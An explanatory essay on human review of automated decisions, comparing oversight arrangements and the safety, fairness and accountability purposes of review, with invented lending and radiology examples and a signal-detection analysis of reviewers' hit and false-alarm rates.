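# Human review of AI decisions: catching errors versus securing fairness and accountability

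## How people are placed in automated decisions

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use automated systems to decide, or help decide, who receives a loan, a job interview, a treatment or a welfare payment. The system's output may be a score, a ranking, a recommendation or a finished decision. Many of these organisations also have a person, the reviewer, examine the output, with the power to change it before or after it takes effect. This is human review, also called human oversight or human-in-the-loop control. The affected person is the applicant, patient or defendant whose case is being decided. An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the output. Organisations want human review both to stop harmful mistakes and to make sure that people are treated fairly and that someone is accountable for how they are treated. They often expect the same reviewer to do both. The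 reviewer may know little about how the system was built, because the organisation that builds it (the provider) is often not the one that uses it to make decisions (the deployer).

A reviewer's position is usually described in relation to a loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts a person "in the loop" if they approve each decision, "on the loop" if they monitor and step in on exceptions, and "over the loop" if they set objectives and check aggregate performance. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds "out of the loop" for systems designed to run without human input. Definitions of "on the loop" vary, though. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, uses it to mean that a person can reverse a fully automated action afterwards. Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) gives the classic case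 as someone watching a dashboard who can intervene at once.

Baum and Laux propose replacing the spatial description with a causal test of whether a decision is made if the person does nothing. The person is a gate if no decision is made without them, and a switch if the process runs without them but they can redirect it. Two adjacent levels on an older scale of automation show the difference. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and goes ahead if they don't. A reviewer who does nothing therefore blocks the decision at level 5 but lets it through at level 6.

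A reviewer's usefulness depends on more than their position in the process. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight. Two of them help in comparing arrangements, namely that the reviewer knows enough about the situation and has the power to make a relevant difference to it. The power needed depends on the job. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone reviewing a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its output and report problems to the provider.

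### Four arrangements

In some arrangements, a reviewer must approve every output before it takes effect. AESIA's guide gives the example of a benefits office, where the system proposes an amount of aid for each family and a public official checks the proposal against the family's economic and social information before settling the amount. In the guide's other example, a doctor validates or adjusts each insulin dose before the patient takes it. The system records both the proposal and the final decision, so anyone with access can later find the overrides. The reviewer sees every case and can change any output in time to prevent harm. But an official who reviews files one at a time cannot easily see how one kind of family fares against another over a year.

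Having a person approve every decision is slow, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that this review degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output too readily instead of looking for information oneself. A reviewer with this bias may approve a wrong output even when the file contains evidence against it.

People can also have the formal power to override a decision but little practical ability to use it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes how Poland's public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change a category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local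 managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

A deployer with more cases than its staff can read may let the system decide most of them and pass on the rest. The rule that picks out the cases for a person is a deferral rule. Computer scientists study such rules as "learning to defer", a line of work that *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) traces to Madras and colleagues in 2018: for each case either the model decides or an expert does. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) gives the best possible rule when every error counts the same. Write x for the information the model has about a case and y for the answer. The system passes the case on when

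P(reviewer is right | x) > max P(y | x),

where the right-hand side is the probability of the most likely answer. Suppose the model puts the chance that an applicant will repay at 70%, and the loan officer is right on 80% of files like this one. The officer gets the case. Had the model's figure been 95%, the model would have kept it.

The same work raises the question of how a person could do better than the true probabilities in this formula. A reviewer who sees only x cannot, because their chance of being right is a weighted average of the probabilities of the possible answers, which cannot exceed the largest of those probabilities. So deferring to the reviewer improves accuracy only if the reviewer has information that the model lacks, perhaps from a phone call to the applicant, or if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

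Other deferral rules need no estimate of the reviewer's skill. Sterz and colleagues describe one in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. The system issues the decision automatically if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has more. For certain tasks, restricting the person to answers in the set improved accuracy.

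Whatever rule selects the cases, the reviewer has the final say on those cases but sees none of the others, so a mistake the model makes with high confidence never reaches the reviewer. The EDPS would like a welfare system to hand over claims that do not fit its criteria, such as those where income records conflict with the declared income, but it warns against assuming that systems will do so. Systems are often poor at assessing their own limits, and one that registers high uncertainty may still continue if nobody has built in a way to hand the case over.

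When people supervise a running system, its decisions take effect unless someone steps in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides this supervision into layers and illustrates them with a tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects the report on a particular patient. In the systemic layer, a clinical safety officer monitors many cases together for drift, a change in the model's performance over time, and may respond by having the model retrained or limiting its use to certain patient groups. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for instance by using patient reports to require retraining. Gaube and colleagues point out that monitoring fairness between groups mostly requires data accumulated over days or weeks.

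A supervisor watching live can still stop a decision, but one who reads the logs every week can only change how the system treats later cases. Baum and Laux count supervision as live if it happens before a decision takes effect, however long the delay, so a weekly review of decisions held for release qualifies. When the volume of decisions is very high, reviewers may check only a representative sample. The EDPS accepts this as practical but notes that the harm may already have happened and that errors outside the sample can go unnoticed.

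The affected person starts an appeal. The reviewer sees the original decision and whatever that person adds, such as a corrected payslip or the reason for a missed payment, and can reverse the decision after it has taken effect. Like the weekly logs, an appeal comes after the decision, but it can correct the individual case. Appeals help only those who complain, and people may not know that an automated system decided about them. The EDPS holds that they need an explanation clear enough to let them challenge the result. It also regards appeals and other complaints as evidence about the system, since they can reveal errors concentrated in particular groups.

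Which arrangement protects people best is disputed. AESIA usually recommends individual approval for high-risk uses and is wary of correction after the fact, because some harms are hard to reverse. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared supervisor may protect people better than an official who clicks "approve" without judging. Their argument is conceptual, with no measurements of its own, and it addresses inattentive review, whereas AESIA's concern is late correction. Deployers can also combine arrangements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests general monitoring for most decisions, with individual approval for those above a certain value or involving vulnerable people.

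### An invented lending example

In this invented example, a lender receives 10,000 applications, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. Half of each group is qualified, meaning they would repay. A model approves or refuses each application. It makes a wrong approval when it approves an unqualified applicant, and a wrong refusal when it refuses a qualified one.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
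|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 405 (9% of qualified) | 95 (19% of qualified) | 500 |
| Wrong approvals | 450 (10% of unqualified) | 50 (10% of unqualified) | 500 |
| All errors | 855 | 145 | 1,000 |
| All approvals | 4,545 (50.5%) | 455 (45.5%) | 5,000 |

The model is right in 90% of cases. It approves 91% of qualified applicants in group A and 81% of those in group B.

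People in other fields speak of false positives and false negatives, but the meaning of those terms depends on what the system is meant to detect. In the EDPS's examples, a bank's fraud filter produces a false positive when it flags a legitimate payment, and a breast cancer test produces a false negative when it misses a tumour. "Wrong approval" and "wrong refusal" make clear which decision the person received.

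The arrangement determines how many of the 1,000 errors a reviewer sees. A loan officer who has to sign off on every output sees all of them, mixed in with 9,000 correct decisions. If she handles only the cases the model refers to her, she sees the errors where the model's confidence was low. A supervisor looks at rates and can count wrong approvals much more easily than wrong refusals, because the accounts show which borrowers defaulted but not which refused applicants would have repaid. Any of the 5,000 refused applicants could appeal, and 500 of them have a good case. Appeals will reveal almost none of the wrong approvals, since few people complain about a loan they have received.

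### What counts as fair, and who answers

Equal approval rates require the lender to approve the same share of each group, whether or not the applicants are qualified. The model misses this standard by five percentage points, approving 50.5% of one group and 45.5% of the other.

A model has equal error rates if it makes mistakes equally often in each group. Whether this model does depends on which mistakes one counts. It wrongly approves 10% of unqualified applicants in both groups, but it wrongly refuses 9% of qualified applicants in A and 19% in B. A difference between groups in decisions or error rates is called a group disparity, a term that is vague unless the writer names the rate.

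Approval rates can become equal even as the model makes more errors. Suppose the model approved 100 unqualified applicants from group B instead of 50. Group B's approvals would rise to 505 out of 1,000, or 50.5%, the same as group A's rate. The 95 qualified applicants the model refused would still have no loan, and the lender would have made 50 more bad loans.

Treating like cases alike is a standard for individuals. Two applicants who match in everything that bears on repayment should get the same answer, regardless of their group or which officer reads the file. Totals cannot show whether the lender meets this standard, so somebody has to decide what makes two applicants alike, such as whether a two-year career break matters, and then compare files. Consistency also does not guarantee equal error rates. A lender can apply one rule to every file and still refuse qualified applicants from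 group B twice as often, if the rule relies on information that predicts repayment less well for them.

Accountability concerns the people behind the decision. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor answers to. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* sets out the same elements as successive steps and allows for rewards as well as penalties. In the lending example, the lender is accountable for its 95 wrong refusals in group B if a regulator or court can demand its reasons, find them inadequate and order it to pay or change its practice. The loan officer may also be accountable to her employer. But signing the refusals does not make her accountable in Bovens's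 sense if her manager never asks about them and they have no consequences for her, good or bad.

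## Two purposes of human review and how they differ

A lender may have an officer check its model's decisions for safety, fairness or accountability. The safety purpose is to stop mistakes before they do harm. The fairness purpose is to find and correct unjust treatment of applicants. The accountability purpose is to have an identifiable person or body explain each decision, correct it if necessary and bear the consequences. Fairness and accountability are usually grouped as one reason for human review, alongside safety, because both concern what an organisation owes to the affected person.

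Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report in *Humans in the Loop* that more than forty government policies in the United States require humans to oversee or take part in algorithmic decisions. But policymakers rarely say what they want the person to achieve, and without a stated goal, nobody can tell whether adding the person has helped.

The purpose of the review also affects who should do it. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argue that a reviewer appointed to ensure accuracy must understand the subject matter, while one appointed to meet legal duties must know the law. If the aim is fairness, they say the organisation should define fairness and decide how to measure it before assigning a reviewer.

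### Six points of comparison

| | Safety | Fairness | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | A wrong or dangerous output does harm | The decision treats a person or group unjustly | Nobody has to explain the decision, correct it or bear its consequences |
| Whether one case shows it | Usually, once someone knows the right answer | Sometimes for an individual; for a group, only many cases do | Yes, when the affected person asks for reasons or redress |
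| Evidence the reviewer needs | Facts that bear on the right answer | The person's circumstances, similar cases, rates for each group, and a standard of fairness | The reasons for the decision and a record of who did what |
| When she must act | Before the harm | Before the decision for an individual; over weeks or months for a group | When recording the reasons, and again when someone challenges them |
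| Whom the review serves | Anyone the error could hurt, including the deployer | Affected people and groups | Affected people, and the regulators, courts or managers who judge the decision |
| What would show that it works | Fewer harmful errors than without the reviewer | Like cases get like answers, and the chosen disparity shrinks | Complaints lead to adequate reasons, corrections and consequences |

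The tool for finding bleeds in head CT scans illustrates all three columns. Gaube and colleagues name missed findings, delayed diagnoses and unnecessary interventions as the risks. If the tool misses a bleed, a radiologist who reads the same scan may find it. She needs the images and the patient's symptoms, and she has to act before the hospital sends the patient home. To learn whether her review works, the hospital can compare the number of bleeds that both she and the tool miss with the number that the tool misses on its own, and make the same comparison for unnecessary interventions.

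Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital looks back over a year and finds that the tool missed 10 of 200 bleeds in men and 20 of 200 in women. A radiologist could have looked for each of the 30 bleeds in the patient's own scan, but no single scan shows that the tool misses twice as many in women. Seeing that requires the sex and confirmed diagnosis of every patient, including those the tool cleared. The finding comes too late for the 20 women, but the hospital can still ask the provider to retrain the tool. If one of the women asks why nobody treated her, the hospital can answer properly only if it recorded what the tool reported, who read the scan and why that doctor agreed.

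A loan officer finds it harder to recognise a wrong output than a radiologist does, because a new applicant has not yet repaid or defaulted. She can check the applicant's file for a mistyped income or a missing payslip, but she cannot learn from it that the model wrongly refuses 9% of qualified applicants in group A and 19% in group B, as in the earlier lending example.

The two settings also differ in whom a safety check helps. A radiologist who catches a missed bleed helps the patient, who is also the person with a claim to fair treatment. A loan officer who stops a wrong approval mainly protects the lender's money, although she may also spare the applicant a debt they cannot pay. A wrong refusal hurts the qualified applicant most, and the lender may never discover it. If the lender judges its officers by defaults alone, it will reward them for stopping bad loans and learn nothing about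 the good ones they refused.

### Nine roles for a person in the loop

Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that a policymaker might want a person to play in an algorithmic decision, and one person can play several at once. They do not group the roles by safety, fairness and accountability, but most fit one of these purposes better than the others.

Of the three forms the corrective role takes, error correction most clearly serves the safety purpose. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. Without human involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often nobody checked and, if no answer came, charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found an error rate of 93%. Where a person had reviewed the allegations, 44% were wrong. The difference suggests that review helped,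 though the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest in other ways, and a 44% error rate is still very bad. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

Situational correction addresses outputs that suit most people but not the person in question. A system that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that the patient can receive a blood transfusion if necessary. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions should question the estimate. The purpose here is safety, but situational correction can also serve fairness, as when a judge departs from sentencing guidelines because they omit a mitigating circumstance.

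Bias correction belongs to the fairness purpose. It covers outputs that may be statistically accurate given the data but still reflect a systemic bias that conflicts with social values. A reviewer who looks only for factual mistakes would miss this bias. But some biased outputs are also factually wrong. Facial recognition has misidentified Black women more often than White men, and Crootof and colleagues suggest this may be why lawmakers in the EU and Colorado wanted people to verify its matches.

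Two further roles mainly serve safety. In a resilience role, the person takes over when the system breaks down, like a pilot when the autopilot sends a plane into a dive. In a friction role, the person is there to slow the system down. For instance, a regulator could require human approval of individual trades to reduce the dangers of high-frequency trading.

Accountability also has two roles. Someone in a justificatory role gives reasons for a decision, so that a person who has lost a job or been denied parole can decide whether to accept or contest it. Someone in an accountability role bears legal or moral responsibility for the result. The dignitary role is closer to fairness. Its supporters hold that an automated decision on a serious matter reduces a person to the data about them, and that human involvement shows respect.

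Three roles serve none of these purposes directly. A "stand-in" is there to show that someone has acted on the risks of automation, whether or not the action works. A "warm body" is there to preserve a job. A person in an interface role helps others use the system, as a tax adviser does when entering a client's details into specialised software. Crootof and colleagues warn that professionals may defend their jobs by claiming that they correct errors. If policymakers accept the claim without checking it, they may overlook other remedies, such as requiring a more accurate algorithm.

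A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while a person who justifies decisions needs to understand how the system reached them but doesn't need the power to change them. An organisation that wants someone to absorb legal liability may need that person only to be present. So a hospital could hire someone who explains decisions very well but prevents no errors, and a lender could give an officer full power to override outputs that she cannot explain to anyone.

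AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) describes a session on fairness and human review run by two doctoral researchers in the Netherlands. They sorted the roles differently, leaving out the interface role and dividing the other eight into those that prevent unfairness or unequally distributed harm and those that are legal or purely performative. They put accuracy, resilience, dignity and friction in the first group and justifying decisions in the second. Calling justification legal or performative fits a reviewer who invents reasons after the fact, but it undervalues one who gives the real reasons, because an applicant who learns that the lender used the wrong income can have the refusal corrected.

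### Three ways oversight might make decisions fairer

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, found three reasons in the literature to think that human oversight serves fairness: a person may correct the system's bias, be accountable for its decisions, and bring empathy and knowledge of the context. These reasons describe what oversight ought to achieve. Corrêa and colleagues do not present them as proof that it succeeds, and they conclude that the EU's AI Act supports them only in part.

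The argument from bias is that a person can notice discrimination that the system would otherwise carry into its decisions. In border control, AI systems analyse passenger records to pick out possible criminals, and police officers review the results before deciding whom to investigate further. One official reason for this review is that officers can counterbalance the system's bias. They can do so only if they have time to examine each case, know enough to challenge the output and do not rely on it too readily. Corrêa and colleagues add that reviewers need to know about the groups and places in which the deployer uses the system. Without that knowledge, an officer may be unable to tell a merely unusual journey from a suspicious one.

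The accountability argument for human review starts from the fact that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot be liable for harm. Liability is meant to compensate victims and deter people from causing harm, and a machine can neither pay damages nor fear having to. If a doctor reviews and confirms each AI diagnosis, a patient harmed by a wrong one can hold the doctor responsible. But a hospital can be liable too, and it usually has more money than the doctor and more control over which system she uses. So accountability requires a person or organisation that can be liable, but not necessarily the reviewer. Corrêa and colleagues accept that a legal entity can be the liable party, and they worry that the burden may fall on individual reviewers, who have the least influence over how the deployer organises their work.

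Their example of empathy is a teacher who notices that a student keeps doing badly. She talks to him and learns that he has a learning disability or is looking after his siblings, so she can extend his deadlines or arrange another form of assessment. A system that only records marks would penalise him. The doctor in the transfusion example adjusted a risk estimate that was wrong for her patient, but the teacher may have nothing to correct because the student's marks accurately reflect his exams. The fairness question is what the school should do about those marks.

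Empathy can also conflict with consistency. Corrêa and colleagues distinguish empathy from fairness, which they associate with treating people by consistent standards, and say only that empathy may lead to fairer results. Suppose a second student has the same troubles at home but is too embarrassed to mention them. If the teacher gives extra time only to the student who confided in her, she treats like cases differently. Crootof and colleagues similarly argue that if reviewers adjust every decision to the individual, the system loses the advantage of treating like cases alike, and the reviewers may add errors. The school could reduce the problem by asking every struggling student about their circumstances, but this would take far more of the teacher's time.

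Explanations of AI outputs are meant to help reviewers, but they may get in the way of empathy. People often avoid working through an explanation, and Corrêa and colleagues cite research in which people took the presence of one as a general sign that the system was competent. A teacher who receives a neat list of reasons for a low grade may feel less need to speak to the student.

### If the model made no errors

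We can test the distinction between the two purposes by asking whether anyone would still need a reviewer if the model made no errors. Suppose the lender's model approved all 5,000 applicants who would repay and refused all 5,000 who would not. An officer could then only make the results less accurate, and overriding 1% of the decisions would add 100 errors. If the only purpose of review were to catch errors, the lender would do better to let the model's decisions stand.

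Real lenders cannot be certain that they have such a model. Someone would have to establish that it made no errors, keep checking as the economy changed, and take over if it broke down. This requires people to monitor the model and be ready to step in, but it does not require an officer to approve every loan.

Whether the fairness purpose would still call for a human reviewer depends on the standard of fairness. Error rates would be equal, at zero in both groups. Approval rates would also be equal, at 50%, but only because half of each group is qualified. If 40% of group B were qualified, the model would approve 50% of A and 40% of B without making any errors. Someone who wants lenders to help make up for past disadvantage might call this gap unjust, while someone who wants the same repayment standard for everyone would not. Reviewing individual files would not resolve this disagreement,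 so the lender would have to decide what its lending policy is meant to achieve.

In other decisions, a person would have more left to judge. If a model could predict exactly which convicted people would commit another crime, a judge would still have to decide how much punishment each of them deserved for what they had already done, how much weight to give to mercy, and whether a sick parent at home should count. An error-free model would make the judge unnecessary only if "error" included mistakes about these questions too. That would assume that the questions have right answers and that the people who built the model knew them.

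Accountability would still be needed even if a model made no errors. An applicant whom a lending model correctly refused may still want to know why, and a regulator may want the lender to defend its criteria. Somebody at the lender has to answer them, but that person does not have to examine each output before it takes effect or be able to change it. The need for accountability therefore does not by itself establish a need for human review.

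The dignitary role may be a reason to keep a person in each decision. Crootof and colleagues describe a strong form of this argument, in which a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human, and a weaker form, in which the person protects dignity by doing something useful, such as considering individual circumstances or giving the affected person a chance to object. Only the strong form holds no matter how well the AI system performs those functions, but it leaves unclear why a human's presence should matter so much.

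In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson look for a justification for human review that does not depend on accuracy, because they expect the argument that people catch machines' mistakes to weaken as machines improve. They argue that some citizens can judge others in a democracy and still be their equals if those who judge could, in principle, change places with those they judge. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror can imagine herself as the defendant because one day she might be. However accurate its verdicts, a machine can never be in the defendant's position, because it cannot stand trial or go to prison.

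The argument is most persuasive where citizens exercise power over each other, as in a criminal court. It is weaker for a private loan, and it has little to do with decisions that are not about people. Crootof and colleagues observe that an incoming missile has no claim, based on dignity, to a human decision about whether to shoot it down. The argument also requires that the person really judges. Jurors who simply adopted a machine's verdict could still change places with the defendant, but they would not have decided his case.

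Affected people may nevertheless prefer the more accurate process. Suppose that juries convicted 50 of every 1,000 innocent defendants and a machine convicted 10. An innocent defendant might well choose the machine, and a juror who imagined herself in his place might choose it for him. Keeping the jury would mean 40 more wrongful convictions for every 1,000 innocent defendants, and it would be hard to tell those 40 people that the process showed them greater respect.

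But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's position does not depend on what each defendant would choose, because a trial is also a way for a community to govern itself, and other citizens have an interest in who holds the power to punish. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a fair procedure belongs to the person on trial or to everyone, and partly about how much accuracy it is worth giving up to have a human decide. Crootof and colleagues cite Tal Zarsky as a critic of the dignity objection. He called it "neo-Luddite" and suggested that assurances of precision, effectiveness and non-discrimination could protect dignity. Crootof and colleagues think the value of a human judge might justify keeping one in sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better.

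Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which a legal decision seemed less legitimate to people as the AI's involvement increased. But the source of the data mattered far more to them than whether a person or an algorithm decided. People may also find a human decision more legitimate without being willing to accept a higher risk of error to get one.

### Unfair outputs as a kind of error

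Some researchers do not separate safety from fairness in this way. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use "errors" to cover both inaccurate and unfair outputs, and argue that effective oversight depends on detecting both reliably. They analyse both using signal detection theory, which separates how well people can recognise an error from how readily they report one. Gaube and colleagues also give oversight a single aim, which is to reduce risk to a sufficient level. They count threats to fundamental rights as risks, along with threats to health and safety, and judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

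There are good reasons for this view. Many unfair outputs are also inaccurate. The people whom MIDAS falsely accused of fraud, for example, suffered an injustice because the system was wrong about them. The causes of poor review also overlap. Sterz and colleagues note that people who rely too much on an automated system may fail to detect both erroneous and unfair outputs. An officer with two minutes per file is likely to miss both a mistyped income and an unreasonable assumption about career breaks, and more time would help her catch both. A deployer that treats unfairness as something reviewers can detect or miss can also test how often they detect it, instead of assuming that well-meaning reviewers will notice.

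Group disparities are harder to describe as errors in outputs. The lender's model wrongly refuses 95 of the 500 qualified applicants in group B. At group A's rate of 9%, it would wrongly refuse 45, but nobody can say which 50 of the 95 make up the difference. An officer who read all 95 files could find a mistake in every one and still miss the disparity, because it is a difference between the two groups' rates. A defender of the single category could reasonably reply that an analyst who compares the rates each month and reports the gap has also detected an error. But that error is in how the system treats groups, and detecting it takes different evidence from the files the officer reads.

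Someone must also decide what would count as unfair. Langer and colleagues find it straightforward to apply signal detection theory to inaccuracy, but say that applying it to unfairness requires choosing a standard. If two loan officers disagree about whether an applicant would repay, they can find out if the lender approves the loan. But even complete knowledge of past loans may not settle whether the lender should equalise approval rates or error rates. Fairness leaves more to settle before a reviewer can look for errors, though people can also disagree about what makes a decision accurate, as Crootof and colleagues point out. Doctors, for example, may differ over whether a tiny bleed that needs no treatment counts as a finding.

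Treating unfairness as an error therefore works best for individual outputs, once the organisation has chosen a standard of fairness. Someone other than the reviewer may have to choose that standard. A loan officer checking a payslip, for example, should not have to decide the lender's policy on group disparities.

### Fair decisions and accountable decisions

A lack of accountability is hard to count as an error that a reviewer detects, because a decision can be correct and fair without anyone having to answer for it. Suppose the lender applies the same rule to everyone and refuses an applicant who would have defaulted. She asks why, and the lender replies only that its system declined her application. No regulator or court can make it say more. She has no way of knowing that the lender treated her like others in the same position, and nobody she can challenge.

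Corrêa and colleagues would count this as a failure of fairness, because they treat accountability as one of fairness's dimensions. The disagreement is partly about words, but separating fairness from accountability makes it easier to see what is missing. The applicant needs reasons and an authority that can test them, rather than a different decision.

Conversely, an officer may sign the mistaken refusal of a qualified applicant from group B so that the letter carries a name. If she had no time to examine the file or no authority to change the result, her signature does nothing to correct the unfairness, and she may take the blame for a system that others chose. Crootof and colleagues describe a similar case, a motor vehicle office clerk who can only tell frustrated customers that the computer will not let her do anything else. The EDPS warns organisations not to use a human in the process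 to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

Even real accountability does not guarantee a fair result. The lender might explain its criteria in full and defend them successfully before a regulator, because the law permits them, yet still refuse qualified applicants from group B twice as often as those from group A. Accountability lets people expose and contest such a practice, and the prospect of paying compensation may persuade a lender to change it. But somebody has to notice the practice first. A refused applicant sees only her own letter, so she cannot tell how often the lender refuses other people who would have repaid.

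## Catching wrong outputs

To catch a wrong output, a reviewer has to notice a possible problem, judge whether the output is wrong, decide to intervene, and do so before any harm occurs. A loan officer might notice that the income in the model's record does not match the applicant's payslip. She has to work out whether the difference matters, because someone who earns slightly less than the record shows may still be able to repay. If she concludes that the model is wrong, she has to be willing to overrule it, even if her manager will want to know why. She also has to act before the lender pays out the loan or sends the refusal.

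An error can get past her at any of these steps. Suppose her files contain 1,000 wrong outputs. She notices something odd in 800 of them, correctly concludes that 720 are wrong, and overrides 640, 600 of them in time. Her hit rate, the share of wrong outputs she overturns in time, is 60%. Training might help with the 80 errors she noticed but misjudged, but it wouldn't help with the 80 she recognised and left alone. Reviewers can leave known errors alone when managers discourage overrides, as some did in Poland's employment service.

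To judge the officer, the lender needs to know her false-alarm rate (the share of correct outputs that she overturns) as well as her hit rate, because an officer who overturned every output would have a hit rate of 100%.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, which Langer and colleagues apply to human oversight, uses both rates. In oversight, sensitivity is reviewers' ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and response bias is how readily they report an error, given the same evidence.

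In signal detection theory, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate*, an observer judges each case by how much evidence it gives that a signal is present. Cases with a signal tend to give more evidence than cases without one, but the two ranges overlap. The observer sets a criterion and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds it. For a loan officer, the signal is an error in the output, and the evidence is whatever in the file counts against that output. Some correct outputs have more evidence against them than some wrong ones, so she cannot catch every error without also overturning some correct outputs.

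The usual formula for sensitivity, which appears in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of case. Writing h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate, sensitivity is

d' = z(h) − z(f)

and the criterion is

c = −[z(h) + z(f)] / 2.

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves, and it is zero for an officer who overturns correct outputs as often as wrong ones. If c is positive, she leans towards accepting outputs, and if it is negative, towards overturning them.

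An officer with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a d' of 1.53 and a c of 0.51. She can tell wrong outputs from correct ones much better than chance, and leans towards accepting outputs.

Suppose her hit rate later drops to 40%. The lender cannot tell from that figure alone whether she has become worse at recognising errors or more reluctant to report them. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that false alarms help distinguish the two, because they rise when sensitivity falls and drop when the observer becomes more reluctant. An officer who recognises fewer errors may need training or more time per file, while a reluctant one may need clearer permission to override.

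### How review can add errors

The lender's model makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 decisions. If the officer reviews all of them with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, she corrects 600 errors and leaves 400. She also overturns 900 of the 9,000 correct outputs. Since the only options are to approve or refuse, each of those overrides creates a new error. The lender ends up with 1,300 errors instead of 1,000, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 87%.

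This happens even though she is six times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one, because the model produces nine times as many correct outputs as wrong ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

h × (share of outputs that are wrong) > f × (share that are correct).

With this officer's rates, the model would have to be wrong in more than one case in seven.

Her review prevents 600 missed errors but adds 900 wrong overrides. Although this increases the total number of errors, it reduces overall harm if a missed error is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a wrong override.

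The officer might also do better by changing how much evidence she requires. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which here is how many times more common a piece of evidence is among wrong outputs than among correct ones. Overriding a case risks the cost of a wrong override if the output was correct, and accepting it risks the cost of a missed error if the output was wrong. Weighing each cost by its probability gives the best threshold. She should override when the likelihood ratio exceeds

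(share correct / share wrong) × (cost of a wrong override / cost of a missed error).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for this lender is a likelihood ratio of 9. Suppose a certain mismatch between payslip and record appears in 18% of wrong outputs and 2% of correct ones, which is a ratio of 9. The mismatch then appears in 180 of the 1,000 wrong outputs and 180 of the 9,000 correct ones. An officer who sees it and knows nothing else has an even chance of being right if she overrides, so only stronger evidence would justify an override.

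Under the bell-curve assumption, the officer in the example overrides at a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2. That is far too quick to override a model that is right nine times out of ten, even though her positive c seemed to show caution. The table compares her with two other officers, one with the same sensitivity who uses the best threshold when missed errors and wrong overrides are equally bad, and one who recognises errors more reliably.

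| Review | d' | c | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Officer in the example (h = 60%, f = 10%) | 1.53 | 0.51 | 600 | 900 | 1,300 |
| Same sensitivity, stricter criterion (h = 25%, f = 1.4%) | 1.53 | 1.43 | 253 | 125 | 872 |
| Higher sensitivity (h = 60%, f = 2%) | 2.31 | 0.90 | 600 | 180 | 580 |

The stricter officer lets three-quarters of the errors through but still reduces the total number. A lender that rewarded officers for the number of errors they caught would favor the other officer, who makes its decisions worse.

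The original officer's criterion would be best for her sensitivity if a missed error were about four times as harmful as a wrong override. If it were two or three times as harmful, her review would be worth having, but she would do better to override less often.

### When a missed error is catastrophic

A reviewer who raises many false alarms can still be valuable if missing an error is disastrous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI tool clears 10,000 head scans and that 100 of them contain a bleed it missed. A radiologist with the same rates as the loan officer would find 60 of the bleeds and order 990 unnecessary examinations. She would raise the total number of errors from 100 to 1,030. But if a missed bleed does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary examination, she would cut the total harm by about half.

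The best threshold here is 99 × 1/100, or just under 1, so the radiologist should act whenever the evidence points more towards a bleed than away from one. With the same sensitivity, she would then find about 78 of the 100 bleeds and order about 2,200 unnecessary examinations, which a hospital might not be able to afford.

The same radiologist should be much slower to dismiss a bleed the tool reports, because a mistake there could send a patient home untreated. A reviewer therefore needs a separate threshold for each way she can change an output. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) argue more generally in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that researchers should study uncertain evidence and uncertain payoffs together, since many real decisions involve both. For instance, a doctor deciding whether to recommend a biopsy must interpret ambiguous signs of disease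 and cannot be sure how the biopsy will turn out.

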